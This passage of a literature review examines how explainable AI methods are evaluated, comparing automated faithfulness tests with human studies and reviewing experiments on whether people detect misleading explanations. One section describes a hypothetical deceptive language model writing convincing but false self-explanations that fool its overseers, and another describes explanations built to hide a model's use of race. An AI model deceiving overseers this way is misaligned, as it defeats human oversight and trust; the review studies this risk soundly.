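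The lowest estimate of how many explainability papers report a human evaluation comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 18,254 papers with explainability terms in the title or abstract. They read the 253 whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Of these, 128 reported a human evaluation, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

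This is almost certainly an undercount, because it counts the other 18,001 papers as having involved no people. Some of them will have described an experiment only in the main text. The search phrases also left out the field's usual term, "user study", so the search could have missed abstracts that used it. Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

Pičulin and colleagues examined 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. The two results are compatible, because even if all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be only 3.3%. Pičulin and colleagues selected only papers with user studies, so their total can't be used to estimate how common such papers are. The same is true of the 97 papers in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*.

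| Count | Papers covered | How they identified human studies | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, at twelve conferences | Read each paper | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 at three machine-learning conferences | Asked a language model about each paper | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with explainability terms in the title or abstract | Searched titles and abstracts, then read 253 papers | 0.7% |
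| Pičulin and colleagues | 607 with user studies | Included only papers that had one | Not applicable |

A reasonable estimate is that between a tenth and a fifth of papers on AI explanations at the major AI conferences include human evaluations. There is less evidence about human-computer interaction (HCI) conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that user studies are more common there, citing a survey by Lai and colleagues, but they did not count papers from those conferences. Suh and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether papers with human evaluations tend to appear at HCI conferences.

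### What practitioners check

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. The survey asked how they had evaluated the correctness of the explanations and allowed more than one answer. Fifteen said they had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 13 had run sanity checks, 12 had used a quantitative metric and 4 had run a user study. Eight had not evaluated correctness, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, yet 26 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

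Jacovi and Goldberg reject the most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, because it measures plausibility. Many people who work with explanations therefore use neither community's preferred evidence. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore automated metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter to their work. However, they did not ask survey respondents about this, and three times as many respondents had used a metric as had run a user study. About 70% of the respondents were academics, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part.

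Five differences may explain why the communities prefer different tests: what they explain, whom they explain it to, what they regard as good science, the resources they need to run a human study, and whether they worry that a model might deceive people. Published work documents the first three, but nobody has measured how much each affects the choice of test. The evidence on resources is mostly anecdotal, and the link between worrying about deception and distrusting user studies is largely an inference.

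### Explaining a decision or a network

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explaining from interpreting. Explaining is meant to help end users understand a model's decisions so that they trust it, while interpreting is meant to show developers and scientists how the model works inside. These goals call for different evidence. A fraud analyst's decisions can show whether a list of features helped her, but not whether 26 attention heads carry out a task in GPT-2 small.

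Critics of the machine-learning community accept some version of this distinction. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that claim to help people, but exempt research on a model's internals that aims at scientific understanding. Suh and colleagues say human evaluation is probably unnecessary when researchers use explanations to make scientific discoveries, since experts can check the discoveries directly, but they believe such cases are a small minority.

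This explains why user studies are rare in circuit research, but not why researchers use deletion tests. Most of the methods that Nauta and colleagues reviewed explain single predictions, and the most common kind of explanation scores the importance of features. An applicant or an analyst might receive this kind of explanation, yet only about a fifth of the papers included a user study. Mechanistic interpretability was the main topic of only 19% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified. Many machine-learning researchers therefore explain the same things as HCI researchers but still choose automated tests.

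### Who is supposed to understand

According to Afroogh and colleagues, some explainable AI projects serve end users who want to know whether to trust a system, while others serve developers who need to debug it or regulators who want to hold someone accountable. The field became organised in 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme with users' trust as its central goal. In the same year, the European Union adopted its data protection regulation, which Afroogh and colleagues credit with establishing a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

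Few researchers seem to have studied those users at first. In a 2017 paper that warned of "inmates running the asylum", Miller, Howe and Sonenberg reviewed 23 papers from that year's workshop on explainable AI at a major AI conference. Suh and colleagues report that only four cited relevant social science, one built a model on it, and none included empirical testing. Miller and colleagues wanted the field to draw on the social and behavioural sciences. Moshkovitz and colleagues place later work by Vaughan and Wallach and by Liao and Varshney in a "human-centered" movement, and agree with it that researchers should start from the people who will use an explanation.

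In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 21 of the 34 respondents intended their explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 17 for experts in other fields and 10 for non-experts. Researchers who write for their peers may skip user studies because they feel they can judge an explanation by reading it themselves, though no one has asked them whether this is the reason. If it is, their confidence may be misplaced. Suh and colleagues cite research in which experts greatly overestimated how well they understood explanation methods they had helped to design.

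### Two ideas of a good experiment

Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, which succeeds only when someone receives and understands it. They also compare it to a drug, which a company must test on patients even when the biology and animal trials are convincing. On this view, a deletion test provides preliminary evidence, like a trial in mice.

Many machine-learning researchers think involving people makes the measurement worse, and Nauta and colleagues collect their arguments. Petsiuk and colleagues, who proposed the deletion and insertion tests, believe leaving people out is fairer to the model. Ancona and colleagues argue that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that are closer to what the network does. Other critics complain that researchers can rarely replicate user studies or compare their results.

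The objection about expectations is strong against studies that ask people which explanation they prefer. Suh and colleagues found many such studies, some of which compared a new method with an obviously bad alternative. The objection is weaker against studies that measure whether people make better decisions, because liking an explanation does not by itself improve a participant's score. Suh and colleagues answer the complaint that participants are biased and unrepresentative by arguing that standard machine-learning data sets have the same faults and researchers use them anyway.

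Some HCI researchers also warn against testing a design on users too early. Greenberg and Buxton, whom Nauta and colleagues cite, argue that it can lead designers to abandon a creative idea or pursue a poor one. So the two communities could agree to use automated tests for new methods and human studies for mature ones, which is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers have a different model of good science. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by researchers at OpenAI. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, a kind of feature attribution for images that researchers were beginning to distrust. A year later, researchers at Anthropic defined the field as reverse engineering, like reconstructing a program's source code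 from the file that a computer runs. Engineers who do this judge their reconstruction by checking it against the program, not by what readers think of it.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) compares mechanistic interpretability to the way scientists study physical systems and draws on neuroscience. Ablating an attention head is similar to studying the effects of brain damage. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that "mechanistic", in its strict sense, implies a claim about cause and effect inside the model.

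Researchers often use the word "mechanistic" more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that it can also refer to any study of a model's internals, any work by a particular social group, or interpretability research in general. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for it, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. So which community a researcher belongs to does not depend only on the evidence they use.

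### Cost, ethics approval and reviewing

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because the studies are slow and expensive, though they describe this as anecdotal. Human studies can also require ethics approval, which a deletion test doesn't need because it has no participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues needed approval from Harvard's review board even to send practitioners a questionnaire. Recruiting paid participants online is quicker than recruiting experts, but Nauta and colleagues cite critics who say that platforms such as Mechanical Turk are largely unregulated and pay workers poorly.

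Cost can't be the whole explanation. Participants cost the same whichever conference a paper is for, yet user studies were almost twice as common at CVPR and ACL as at the three machine-learning conferences. Researchers can also run a human study cheaply if they accept weaker evidence. Suh and colleagues found several evaluations with only two or three experts, and 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

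The conferences might differ more because they reward different work. In the survey of 617 papers, 77% proposed a new explanation method. Srinivas recalls in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that he and his co-organisers set up a workshop on applications of explainable AI and were surprised by how few papers on applications they received. At that workshop and a later one, most submissions proposed new methods. If reviewers expect a new method that scores better than its rivals, a researcher with limited time will spend it on producing one.

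Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a contribution in its own right, and Pičulin and colleagues want the AI community to value good user studies more. Both requests imply that reviewers undervalue this work. That is plausible, but neither team shows that a user study makes a paper less likely to be accepted. The small number of such submissions doesn't show that reviewers reject them either.

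### Models that might mislead their overseers

Many people who joined mechanistic interpretability when it turned to language models came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that these newcomers were often drawn by the argument that language models pose an existential risk, and that understanding the models better could reduce it. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, online forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing it because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Charities in the effective altruism movement, which funds work on such risks, gave millions of dollars in research grants.

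This concern gives researchers a reason to distrust evidence from users. Suppose a company has staff oversee a language model that writes explanations of its own decisions. If the model is deceptive, its explanations might be clear, convincing and false, and the staff would rate them highly. Measuring the staff's decisions instead would help only if the model misbehaved during the study. Barez and colleagues raise the same concern about tests of outward behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe document the safety motive, but they don't report that it led anyone to reject user studies.

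That motive can't be the origin of intervention tests either. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that researchers in language processing were already using causal interventions to check claims about models' internals before the newcomers arrived. The 2020 study by Vig and colleagues is one example. Concern about AI risk brought more people and money to this research, although some in the AI safety community doubt that mechanistic interpretability is very useful.

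### Researchers on both sides

The newcomers' arrival caused a dispute among researchers who accepted much the same evidence. Language-processing researchers had held a workshop on interpreting neural networks since 2018, and several complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods and ignoring their papers. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports the newcomers' reply that detailed mechanistic explanations offered deeper insight into how models behave. Saphra and Wiegreffe see signs of reconciliation, as established researchers now speak at mechanistic interpretability meetings and many have adopted the label for their own work.

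Some researchers have also worked on both sides of the larger divide between human studies and automated tests. Been Kim co-wrote the 2017 paper that put people at the centre of evaluation, and two years later she helped propose remove-and-retrain, which involves no participants. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan helped run the apartment-price experiments and co-wrote the human-centred agenda with Wallach. She, Moshkovitz and their colleagues also published a paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which they urge readers to work with HCI researchers. Pičulin and colleagues had published their paper calling for better user studies at the same conference a year earlier.

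## Do more faithful explanations help people more?

The choice between automated tests and human studies matters partly because different explanations can do best in each. This can happen even with a loan model simple enough to work out by hand.

The model looks at two facts about an applicant. Let p be 1 if she has a steady job and 0 if not, and let q be 1 if she has savings and 0 if not. The model calculates

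score = 0.1 + 0.8 × max(p, q)

and approves any score above 0.5, so either fact is enough. One applicant has both, scores 0.9 and receives the explanation "approved because of your steady job".

A deletion test sets p to 0. Her savings keep the maximum at 1, so the score stays at 0.9 and the explanation fails. A sufficiency test keeps p and sets q to 0. The score is again 0.9, so the same explanation passes. In an intervention test, a researcher takes unit 1, the internal unit that holds max(p, q), and overwrites it with its value from an applicant who has neither a job nor savings. The score falls to 0.1 and the model refuses the loan. An explanation that names unit 1 passes this test, but the applicant would learn nothing from hearing that unit 1 was active.

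Now suppose a loan officer predicts the model's decisions by treating the explanation as a rule that the model approves people with steady jobs. If all four combinations of job and savings are equally common, she is right about three of them and wrong about applicants who have only savings. She would do just as well by always guessing approval, because the model approves three of the four. If jobs and savings always go together and half of applicants have both, her rule is right every time, compared with half the time for always guessing approval.

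| Applicants | Always guess approval | "Approves people with a job" | "Approves people with a job or savings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four combinations, equally common | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Job and savings always together, half have both | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The rule in the last column describes the model completely. It adds 25 points more than the shorter rule for the first set of applicants, but the same amount for the second. How useful an explanation is therefore depends on how accurately it describes the model, which cases people face, and how well they would do without it.

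The baseline also depends on what people already know. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged a language model's solutions to problems. Participants who said they knew the answer immediately were most accurate when they saw the solution alone, while those who could not solve the problem did much better with an explanation.

### Deletion scores and utility on three image tasks

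*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* compares faithfulness scores with utility most directly. Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk to test six attribution methods on three image classifiers. The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two plant families by fine details of their leaves. The third often confused the two species it had to distinguish, kit foxes and red foxes, in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories.

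Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images, and repeated this twice with other images. While studying, each person saw one kind of heat map, no heat map, or a placebo that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the classifier. Nobody saw heat maps during the predictions, so the maps could not reveal the classifier's answers. Colin and colleagues define utility as the accuracy of people who studied with heat maps divided by the accuracy of people who studied without them, so a score of 1 means no benefit.

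| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no heat map for the huskies. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

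Colin and colleagues then plotted utility against deletion scores. They describe the relationship as weak and possibly negative, though they give no coefficient in the text. On the two tasks where heat maps helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. Insertion scores and a third measure of faithfulness did not predict utility any better.

They suspect that heat maps fail when people need to know which feature of a region the classifier used, as well as which region. A map can mark a fox's ears without showing whether their shape or their width mattered. To test this, they measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked, and found that utility was much lower where the regions were more alike. They suggest that heat maps may stop helping above a certain level of similarity, which is plausible, but their results don't support a sharp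 cut-off. Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 for similarity on the leaves, slightly above the highest score for any method on the foxes, and it still helped people significantly.

### Two studies that did not test faithfulness

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, also found that automatic scores correlate poorly with human performance, but the scores they tested do not measure faithfulness. They asked 320 online participants whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Half judged ImageNet photographs and half judged a harder set of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the classifier's label and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map from one of two attribution methods, a placebo map that marked the main object without using the classifier, or the three most similar training images with the same label.

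For 150 correctly labelled photographs from each set, Nguyen and colleagues compared the heat maps with boxes that people had drawn around the object. They measured the match in three ways and correlated each measure with participants' accuracy. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

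Overlap with a hand-drawn box measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, a faithful heat map marks the snow outside the box around the dog and scores badly. The measurements were also noisy, because the design guaranteed only two participants for each combination of photograph and heat map. So the study gives good reason to distrust these overlap scores, but it can't show whether more faithful heat maps would have helped.

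The study by Nguyen and colleagues does show that how useful explanations are depends heavily on the mix of cases. The full set of dog photographs included some that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier, and two thirds of the labels were wrong. On this set, people who saw similar training images were right 57.2% of the time, compared with 61.7% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. When the researchers left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest to match the classifier's ordinary performance, people who saw the training images did best of all, at 82.9%.

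Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, tested how well 62 Mechanical Turk workers and a model could tell happy faces from angry ones in partly hidden photographs. Each photograph showed only the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest, starting with 5% of the image and rising to 60%. People consistently did best with pixels chosen by Guided Backprop and worst with those chosen by the plain gradient. The model's results produced no stable ranking of the methods, and in some cases the plain gradient came first.

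The title ends with "Are Not Correlated", but Biessmann and Refiano report no correlation coefficient. Their participants also had to recognise an emotion, not predict the model's output. A heat map that left the mouth visible would help a person see a smile even if the model had relied on the forehead. The experiment therefore shows which pixels are informative to people, and these may differ from the pixels a faithful explanation would mark.

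### Making explanations wrong by a known amount

Heat maps from different methods differ in sharpness and complexity as well as faithfulness, and any of these might affect how useful they are. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by building explanations that differed only in correctness.

Baer and colleagues showed 200 online participants jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained an added peak or valley, which determined its class but was hard to distinguish from the random bumps around it. A heat map marked a region of the curve but didn't show whether it contained a peak or a valley. For one group, the marked region matched the peak or valley exactly. For the others, the researchers slid it sideways until it was 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback,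 then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

With fully correct heat maps, participants were right 69.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 62.5% at 85% correctness, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Accuracy was statistically significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The difference between 70% and 55% was not significant, and the data ruled out a loss of 10 points or more.

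The first two drops in accuracy are about the same size, 6.6 and 8.1 points, and accuracy had little room to fall after that because it was already close to guessing. A steady decline that stops near 50% would therefore fit these results as well as the threshold that Baer and colleagues see somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness.

Even fully correct heat maps did not help everyone. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of the 23 could say afterwards that the AI looked for peaks and valleys. Six of the 51 described only the heat map itself when asked what pattern the AI used, so they may not have understood what the map was for.

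This is the best evidence that faithfulness can affect utility, because Baer and colleagues changed faithfulness directly and the task gave people little else to go on. The evidence has two important limits. No group worked without a heat map, so we can't tell whether the worst maps were useless or harmful. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so a heat map that was right about the AI was also right about the curve. When a real model is wrong, a heat map can describe it accurately and still mislead people about the curve.

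### Fraud analysts and eight kinds of Shapley value

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, returned to fraud review and similar risk decisions. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates. The versions differ in how they treat a missing feature. For example, one replaces it with zero, while another draws a value from similar cases. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with one of the eight versions or with no explanation. The screen layout stayed the same throughout.

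No version reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly raised the odds of people reporting higher confidence, by about half. The version that replaced missing features with zero had the best average deletion score, but participants rated it the most confusing. Across individual cases, none of the standard automated scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and people tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features.

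Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the automated scores are decoupled from "decision utility". They did not test this directly, because they compared the scores with clarity and confidence, not accuracy. Their estimates of accuracy are also imprecise. For the version with the best result, an analyst who was right 80% of the time without explanations might be right about 76% to 87% of the time with them.

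*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that automated scores matched people's ratings only weakly, and that combining several scores did not reliably improve the match. But people rated how good the explanations seemed, so this study also did not measure how much the explanations helped them.

### Language models as explainers and participants

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested the explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model might read a patient's details, say whether the patient has heart disease and explain why. A second language model then predicted the first one's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

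normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Raising accuracy from 80% to 86% achieves 30% of the possible gain (0.06 ÷ 0.20). Across the 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But 5% to 15% of the models' own explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

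These results are encouraging, but they can't show that faithfulness makes explanations useful, because Mayne and colleagues define a more faithful explanation as one that improves prediction more. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures usefulness with much the same kind of test, with both people and language models making the predictions. Whether the result is called faithfulness or usefulness is therefore partly a choice of label.

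The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' experiment were also all language models, which might make good use of an explanation that a busy doctor would skim. Sun goes further and treats an automated predictor's accuracy as an estimate of utility for people, because earlier research found that the two were positively correlated. This may be reasonable when people need to predict the model, but it is riskier when they need to make a decision. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, even how well people themselves predicted the model was a poor guide to how well they made decisions.

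### What a weak correlation shows

A weak correlation between deletion scores and utility could mean that faithfulness hardly matters to people. It could also arise in several other ways.

The deletion score may be a poor measure of faithfulness. On the hand-built network of Zhang, Li and colleagues, its correlation with the truth was about 0.5 or 0.6. Suppose the score correlates at 0.5 with faithfulness, faithfulness correlates at 0.5 with utility, and the score's errors are unrelated to utility. The expected correlation between the score and utility is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Colin and colleagues had 18 combinations of method and task, or 12 without the fox task. With 12 independent points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a real relationship.

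The methods may also be too similar in correctness to show an effect. Baer and colleagues found a 16.5-point difference when they compared heat maps that were 100% and 55% correct, but they would have found no effect if they had compared only 70% with 55%. Researchers who test a handful of popular attribution methods do not know how much the methods differ in correctness.

In some experiments, the explanations did not seem to help people at all. None of the heat maps helped with the foxes, and none of the Shapley values clearly improved the analysts' accuracy. When no method helps, the differences between methods are mostly due to chance, so even a perfect measure of faithfulness could not predict them.

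*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) instead attributes weak results in human studies to people's biases and other psychological factors, and argues that human judgement is not enough to validate explanation methods. This is right for testing whether an explanation is faithful, but people's biases partly determine whether it helps them. For example, a fraud analyst who misreads a bar chart in an experiment will probably misread it at work too.

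None of these defences of faithfulness shows that the deletion score predicts how useful an explanation will be. A developer choosing a heat map has to rely on existing scores and methods, despite their errors, and in the experiment by Colin and colleagues the scores would have been a poor guide. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using such scores to debug explanations but not to predict how people will respond to them. Testing explanations directly on people can be fairly cheap if the task suits lay participants. Colin and colleagues put the cost at about $50 for each method on each task.

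### Usually necessary, never enough

A faithful explanation is useful only if someone understands it and it adds something to what she would have done anyway. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, many people who saw fully correct heat maps still predicted the AI little better than by guessing. In the loan example, an explanation that names the unit holding max(p, q) is faithful but gives the officer nothing to act on.

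The argument that faithfulness is usually necessary depends on the cases changing. If jobs and savings always go together, the officer's incomplete rule predicts the model's decisions perfectly. But if the bank starts lending to retired people who have savings but no job, the model approves them when the officer expects it to refuse. Her long record of correct predictions gave her no reason to expect the mistake. With the complete rule, she would have been right about the new applicants too.

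Unfaithful heat maps like those Jacovi and Goldberg imagined can still help people decide whether to accept an output. But their value depends on a correlation that may not last, and a convincing but false explanation can do harm in the meantime. Someone who has to predict how a model will behave in new situations needs an explanation that is correct about the parts of the model that matter there, but it can be wrong about the rest. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task. Nobody has measured how much faithfulness is enough for a real model and task, and Baer and colleagues could only narrow it down for their artificial curves.

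## Can people tell when an explanation is false?

An unfaithful explanation does less harm if readers notice that something is wrong. In most experiments on this question, they seldom notice. But the experiments cover different faults. Some use a false explanation, others an accurate explanation of a bad model, and others a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer.

### Heat maps that hardly depend on the model

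Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on the model they are supposed to explain. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, working one layer at a time from the output and drawing a new heat map after each step. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that explained the trained network should have changed a great deal.

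A second test used a new network trained on the same images with their labels shuffled. This network can memorise the shuffled labels, but it does no better than guessing on new images. If its heat maps resemble those of a properly trained network, the maps give no information about how images relate to their correct labels.

Grad-CAM passed these tests, as did the plain gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed no matter how many layers were random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any model.

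Viewers miss this because an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of how a classifier recognised a bird. They see only one map, and nothing in it shows that a network with random weights would have produced the same outline.

The picture itself can dominate a Gradient × Input map, because the method multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. For example, four pixels from a white digit on a black background might have values 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the trained network's gradients are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and −0.5, the map is 0, 0, 0.8 and −0.5. If a random network's gradients are −0.6, 0.9, −0.4 and 0.7, the map is 0, 0, −0.4 and 0.7. Both maps trace the digit, although the signs are reversed. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in real maps from this method and from Integrated Gradients. The bird remained visible after they had randomised several layers, but when they took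 the signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately.

This may also explain why people in Biessmann and Refiano's experiment recognised emotions best from the pixels that Guided Backprop selected. Outlines help a person see a face whether or not the classifier relied on them.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the weight test depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, maps from trained networks marked that object and looked different from a random network's maps. Guided Backprop passed this version of the test, so it is at least somewhat sensitive to the model. However, a user who sees an ordinary photograph of one bird still cannot tell how much the map depends on the classifier.

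Passing the test does not make a map correct either. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to its own heat maps, found that they changed, and took this as a sign that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, so an arbitrary formula that turned weights into coloured pixels would also pass.

### Data scientists who explained the faults away

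People who build models for a living also miss faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted income from census records. Each had charts from either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age.

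The participants answered questions designed to bring out six common problems. Any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem, yet on average they noticed only 2.5 of the six. Four of the eleven questioned the jump at 38, and one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. The participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The charts in this study were accurate, and the data scientists could have used them to find the fault, but several used them to justify what they saw.

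Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning and gave about half of them false charts, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Compared with people who saw the real charts, this group was less confident that the model was reasonable but about as confident in the explanations. They were also no more likely to voice suspicions or to rate the model unready for use. They seem to have noticed that something was odd and blamed the model rather than the chart.

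About two thirds of participants across both groups rated the model favourably for deployment. This is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it looks, because the model was about 90% accurate on test data and participants faced no consequences for a poor recommendation.

### An explanation that left out race

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to write misleading explanations. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use when it advises judges on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider past jail terms and missed court dates. They then built a model that used race and gender and ignored past jail terms and missed court dates, along with three explanations of it as if-then rules. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would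 trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

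Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but a gap between 9% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. The students did not reason badly, since they were right to object to a model using race, and nothing on the screen showed that this one did.

The third explanation could agree with the model so often because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the agreement can be perfect. Suppose a model uses only a forbidden feature x₂ and outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0, but according to the explanation it uses only a permitted feature x₁ and outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the explanation predicts every output correctly even though it names the wrong feature.

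Forward simulation would give such an explanation a high score. A student who applied the third set of rules would predict the bail model's output correctly 98.2% of the time. Pinto and Paquette's argument that nobody could predict a model from an explanation that misdescribes it holds only for cases in which the misdescription changes the prediction.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also let the six remaining students question the model, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. Letting people question a model is a promising remedy, but six students are too few to show how well it works, and they had to know what to ask.

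### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

Engineers who check a model for hidden faults usually don't know which faults to look for. To study this situation, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted visual cues in training images that a model could use as shortcuts. In one set of hand X-rays, every image of a child before puberty carried a hospital's tag. Other cues were stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes. They kept models that then moved more than 85% of these images into the class associated with the cue, and compared them with models that moved fewer than 10%.

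When an image contained the tag, the heat maps usually marked it, but they also tended to mark it for comparison models that ignored it. The comparison models' maps scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to a map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. Guided Backprop was best at finding the tag but also raised the most false alarms. None of the heat maps reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

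The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median rating, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), for models that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
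| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty models. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as a tag, affects a class, so it can expose a shortcut only if someone thinks to test for it. Without a warning, the explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3. But a rating of 3 means that the participants were unsure, so it doesn't show that they had discovered the classifier's reliance on a tag.

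*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to score how well each method does this. The score is based on comparing explanations of models that have a shortcut with explanations of models that don't. A difference would show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but a hospital that buys one model has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

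### Good arguments for wrong answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews, or answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the LSAT, and paid bonuses for accuracy. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. Each group had around 100 people.

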